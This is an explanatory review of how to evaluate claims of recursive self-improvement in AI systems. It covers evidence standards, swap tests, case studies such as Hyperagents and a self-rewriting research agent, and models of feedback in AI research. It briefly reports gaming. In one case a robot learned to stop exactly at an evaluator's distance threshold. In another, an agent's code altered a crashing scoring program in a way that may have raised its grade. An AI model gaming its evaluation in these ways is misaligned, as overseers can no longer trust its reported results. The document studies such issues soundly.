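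*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines recursive self-improvement formally. Each program in a finite set has fixed probabilities of writing each program in the set. A program's score is the average number of steps needed to reach the best program from it, and the system adopts a new program if its score is lower. In Wang's example with four programs, one writes the best program three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Another chooses among all four at random and needs 8/3. A third never writes the best program directly, but it often writes the one that needs 4/3 steps, so its average is about 3.1.

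In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. But Wang calculated the scores in advance, which took longer than checking every program to find the best one. Developers of real systems have to estimate these scores by experiment.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems.

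| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the initial one | Both systems tested on held-out tasks with equal budgets, by a grader that doesn't share the development grader's errors |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Each retained version tested on the same held-out tasks |
| Repeatability | The process produces gains when someone runs it again | Held-out results from at least two independent runs with the same start |
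| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting system with the same budget |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver grow over time | Repeated comparisons of improvers over a stated period, with the total cost |

A system with a fixed improver can meet the first three standards. An improver can also get better while the system's scores level off, because few gains remain. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for each claim.

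The number of accepted changes is not evidence for any of the five. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robot that went through 123 rounds of improvement and adopted new skills only after they passed several tests, but never completed its target task. The evaluator counted an object as reached once the robot was within a certain distance of it, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

Another of their examples shows why testing whether gains accumulate requires a test after each round. A system for reading electrocardiograms cut its error rate on its feedback data from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, its average gain was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a large improvement, but not that the improvement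 had almost stopped.

### The swap test

In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together. Suppose a system starts with a score of 60 and its original improver adds 10 points in the first round, but several rounds later the system scores 85 and its modified improver adds only 4. The improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while the remaining gains became harder to find. The table shows two possibilities.

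| Improver and starting score | Gain if the later improver is better | Gain if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver, from 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Original improver, from 85 | 1 | 4 |
| Later improver, from 60 | 14 | 10 |
| Later improver, from 85 | 4 | 4 |

The run produces only the results in the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system always determines which improver it has, more runs of the same kind cannot show which of the two explanations is correct.

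A swap test checks whether a later version of the improver produces larger gains than an earlier one. The tester makes identical copies of one starting system, gives some to the earlier improver and the rest to the later one, and allows each improver the same budget. The tester then compares the resulting systems on held-out tasks. In a study of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other.

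The copies must be identical, because two systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the earlier improver started with the first system and the later improver with the second, the later improver would appear far better even if both improvers were equally good.

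The test also needs several runs of each improver. If the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the later improver is really 4 points better, a standard calculation shows that each improver needs about ten runs for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. That takes a lot of computing time when one run lasts days.

Giving both improvers equal budgets in the test doesn't account for the resources used to create the later one. If creating it took as much as 100 ordinary rounds, it might have to run for a long time before its gains made up for that. The result can also depend on the language model used. In a 2024 study of a program called STOP, the self-improved improver did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

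Many researchers run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so this method doesn't directly compare an earlier improver with a later one.

Even a successful swap test doesn't show that the system improved its own improver, since a person or a fixed program could have made the change. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, therefore set two conditions for recursion. What the system learned from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improved improver must then help to produce its own next improvement. They reviewed work on robots and other physical systems and found studies in which a robot had improved its behaviour or its way of learning, but none that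 had isolated a gain due to recursion. Testing this is also harder on robots than on software, because each trial takes time and wears out the hardware, and restoring an old program doesn't repair physical damage.

### How often researchers make the right comparison

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large preprint archive for papers submitted by 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working improvement process and an experiment to evaluate it. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

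| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks never used for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Held-out results from two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Held-out tests across rounds, among studies that claim accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Swap test with equal budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

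Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison. Four ran the full swap test, three used identical starting systems but did not state that the budgets were equal, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made some other comparison. The new process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but most of the comparisons could not show that a later improver was better than an earlier one. The improvers in studies that lacked such a test may still have improved.

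The 60 per cent figure is probably too high. An AI assistant first classified every paper, and a person independently classified a random sample of 30. They disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who did not know who had made which classification, sided with the person on 174 of those. The final sample included 22 studies whose researchers called their system recursively self-improving. Of these, 45 per cent used tasks kept out of selection and 14 per cent reported held-out results from repeated runs. Both figures are lower than in the full census, but the gap between them remains.

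The count of swap tests is more dependable, because an independent coder examined every study that claimed a better improver. The coder agreed with the original classification of the type of comparison in 81 per cent of cases. The search missed papers that describe similar systems without using the search phrase, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known works, most of which their search had not found. Eight of those claimed a better improver, but only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting points and equal budgets.

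### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written for coding, to decide what each agent should try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed.

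The researchers ran the system on two kinds of task at once. The agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, the formulas used to train a simulated robot in a particular behaviour. During the search, the agents had to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds, and the table gives the median score on held-out tasks.

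| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a frozen improver or no archive, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the early gain came from learning the format rather than from judging papers better.

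The researchers then tested whether the improver would help in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They moved different parts of the evolved agents into the new domain, froze the improver and ran it for 50 rounds.

| Parts transferred | Median gain on held-out tasks | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
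| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Comparing transferring nothing with transferring only the meta agent is close to a swap test, because both conditions start with the initial task agent and run for the same number of rounds, although equal numbers of rounds may still involve different amounts of computation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng excluded Hyperagents from their swap tests on the grounds that its transfer experiment moved the task agent and meta agent together. The version of Hyperagents dated 3 November 2026 includes separate transfers, so that objection does not apply to it.

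The result is good evidence that the later improver was better from this starting point. The evolved meta agents had learned to keep records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which could help in any domain. But the initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so an improver that could fix the format had a large advantage. The test is weaker evidence of which improver would do better with an agent that already worked.

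The advantage was also much smaller in a longer experiment. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, systems that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and those that began with the initial agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer may have saved time without leading to a better final system. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

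*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecasting component to Hyperagents. Before the system tests a change, the forecaster predicts the result on each task. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's, the meta agent can revise the change once. The system also revises the forecaster from time to time, and keeps the new version only if it predicts later results better.

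On 166 held-out coding tasks, agents from this system gained a median of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary Hyperagents. The researchers also averaged the best score so far over each run, which is higher when progress comes early. By this measure, the new system was 46 per cent ahead after 40 rounds. When the models processed equal amounts of text, its lead fell to 10.9 per cent, because forecasts and revisions also use computation.

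Xie and colleagues also tested the forecaster separately. They took one that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and used it in mathematical grading, leaving the initial task and meta agents unchanged. The system improved more effectively than it did with a new forecaster, so the advantage came from the forecaster.

### An AI research agent that rewrites its own code

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that improves programs by running experiments on them. They work for Weco AI, which makes the agent. Their system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a new version if it gets a higher average score on data the research agent cannot see.

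Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. One change made the agent explore several approaches instead of always refining the best solution so far. Another replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which left more of the budget for experiments.

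The product claim has good support. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. The evidence for accumulation is weaker because the researchers tested only the initial agent, the version from step 47 and the final version from step 85 on these benchmarks, and the step 47 version beat the final one on two of the four.

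Part of the rise in grade may also come from a change to the scoring. On one task, a single failed test case made the scoring program crash on all the others, and the final agent's code included a fix for this. The fix was sensible, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

The eight-day run provides no evidence of a better improver, because the engineers' agent drove the outer loop throughout. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. The engineers' agent and the step 47 agent each served as the outer agent, trying to improve identical copies of the step 47 agent for 50 steps. After three runs each, the average final grade was 0.782 with the engineers' agent and 0.780 with the step 47 agent.

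The step 47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers called the result inconclusive. The final grades were also measured on the same tasks used to select changes. A stronger test would need more runs and a held-out evaluation of every final agent, which the researchers considered too expensive.

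### When a good agent has poor descendants

A system that keeps many versions has to choose which to develop further. The highest scorer may not be the best choice, because good agents don't necessarily produce good successors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers found that a self-modifying coding agent's benchmark score can differ from the performance of its descendants.

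Suppose agent P scores 50 per cent and its three descendants score 49, 50 and 51. Agent Q scores 45, but its descendants score 52, 55 and 58. P is the better of the two to use today, but a developer looking for a better agent should continue from Q. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide its search.

This method works only once an agent has descendants to test. It also doesn't show whether Q is an excellent improver or has a design that any improver could easily develop. A swap test could distinguish the two by giving P's and Q's improvers the same agent to work on.

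Choosing ancestors in this way doesn't guarantee that gains will carry over to other tasks. The developers of a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, compared the two methods on coding. On the held-out benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the harness from their search gained 10 points, while the one from the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4.

### Measures of AI companies' research

An AI company relies on researchers and computers as well as its models to improve its software, so rerunning the whole process with an earlier combination of all three would be extremely difficult. Companies use indirect measures instead. Anthropic, for example, estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026, it estimated that this share had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models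 to make the ratings behind the estimates.

The share of work that Claude leads does not show how much faster the company's research has become. Suppose research tasks are done one after another, and Claude takes over tasks that used to fill 26 per cent of the time. Even if Claude did them instantly, the remaining work would take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also made experiments possible that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking its work.

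Anthropic also tests whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed there. This is closer to what matters, but the result depends on how the company measures progress and which earlier period it uses as the baseline. METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate also required a judgement about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Even a lasting doubling would not show that improvements compound, because a new tool could double researchers' output once and never improve again, leaving progress at twice the old rate with no further acceleration.

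Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes mathematically when the feedback would sustain itself. His measure is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

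Suppose a small gain in capability could raise research productivity by 5 per cent, but testing delays and a shortage of computers limit the actual increase to 60 per cent of that, or 3 per cent. If the same gain also makes further progress 4 per cent harder, R is 0.75. If research achieved 90 per cent of the potential increase instead, R would rise to about 1.13, even with the same AI model.

In Burtsev's basic model, buying more computers or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of self-sustaining feedback, and R could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. It could fall below 1 again as the remaining problems became harder. Burtsev reports that Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold, expressed in elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another rises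 by 1 per cent).

One company's figures can also miss feedback between companies. Suppose two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements passed on from the other add 0.4. The combined R is 1.1, so improvement could sustain itself across the two companies even though it could not within either one alone.

These models identify what to measure, but Burtsev notes that current evaluations do not show how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development. Anthropic's training-code test measures a small part of this, because each new model starts with the same program. A company could measure more of it by giving some research teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, with the same starting code and computing budget, and comparing the AI systems they produced. It would need enough teams to separate the effect of the model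 from differences in the researchers' skill.
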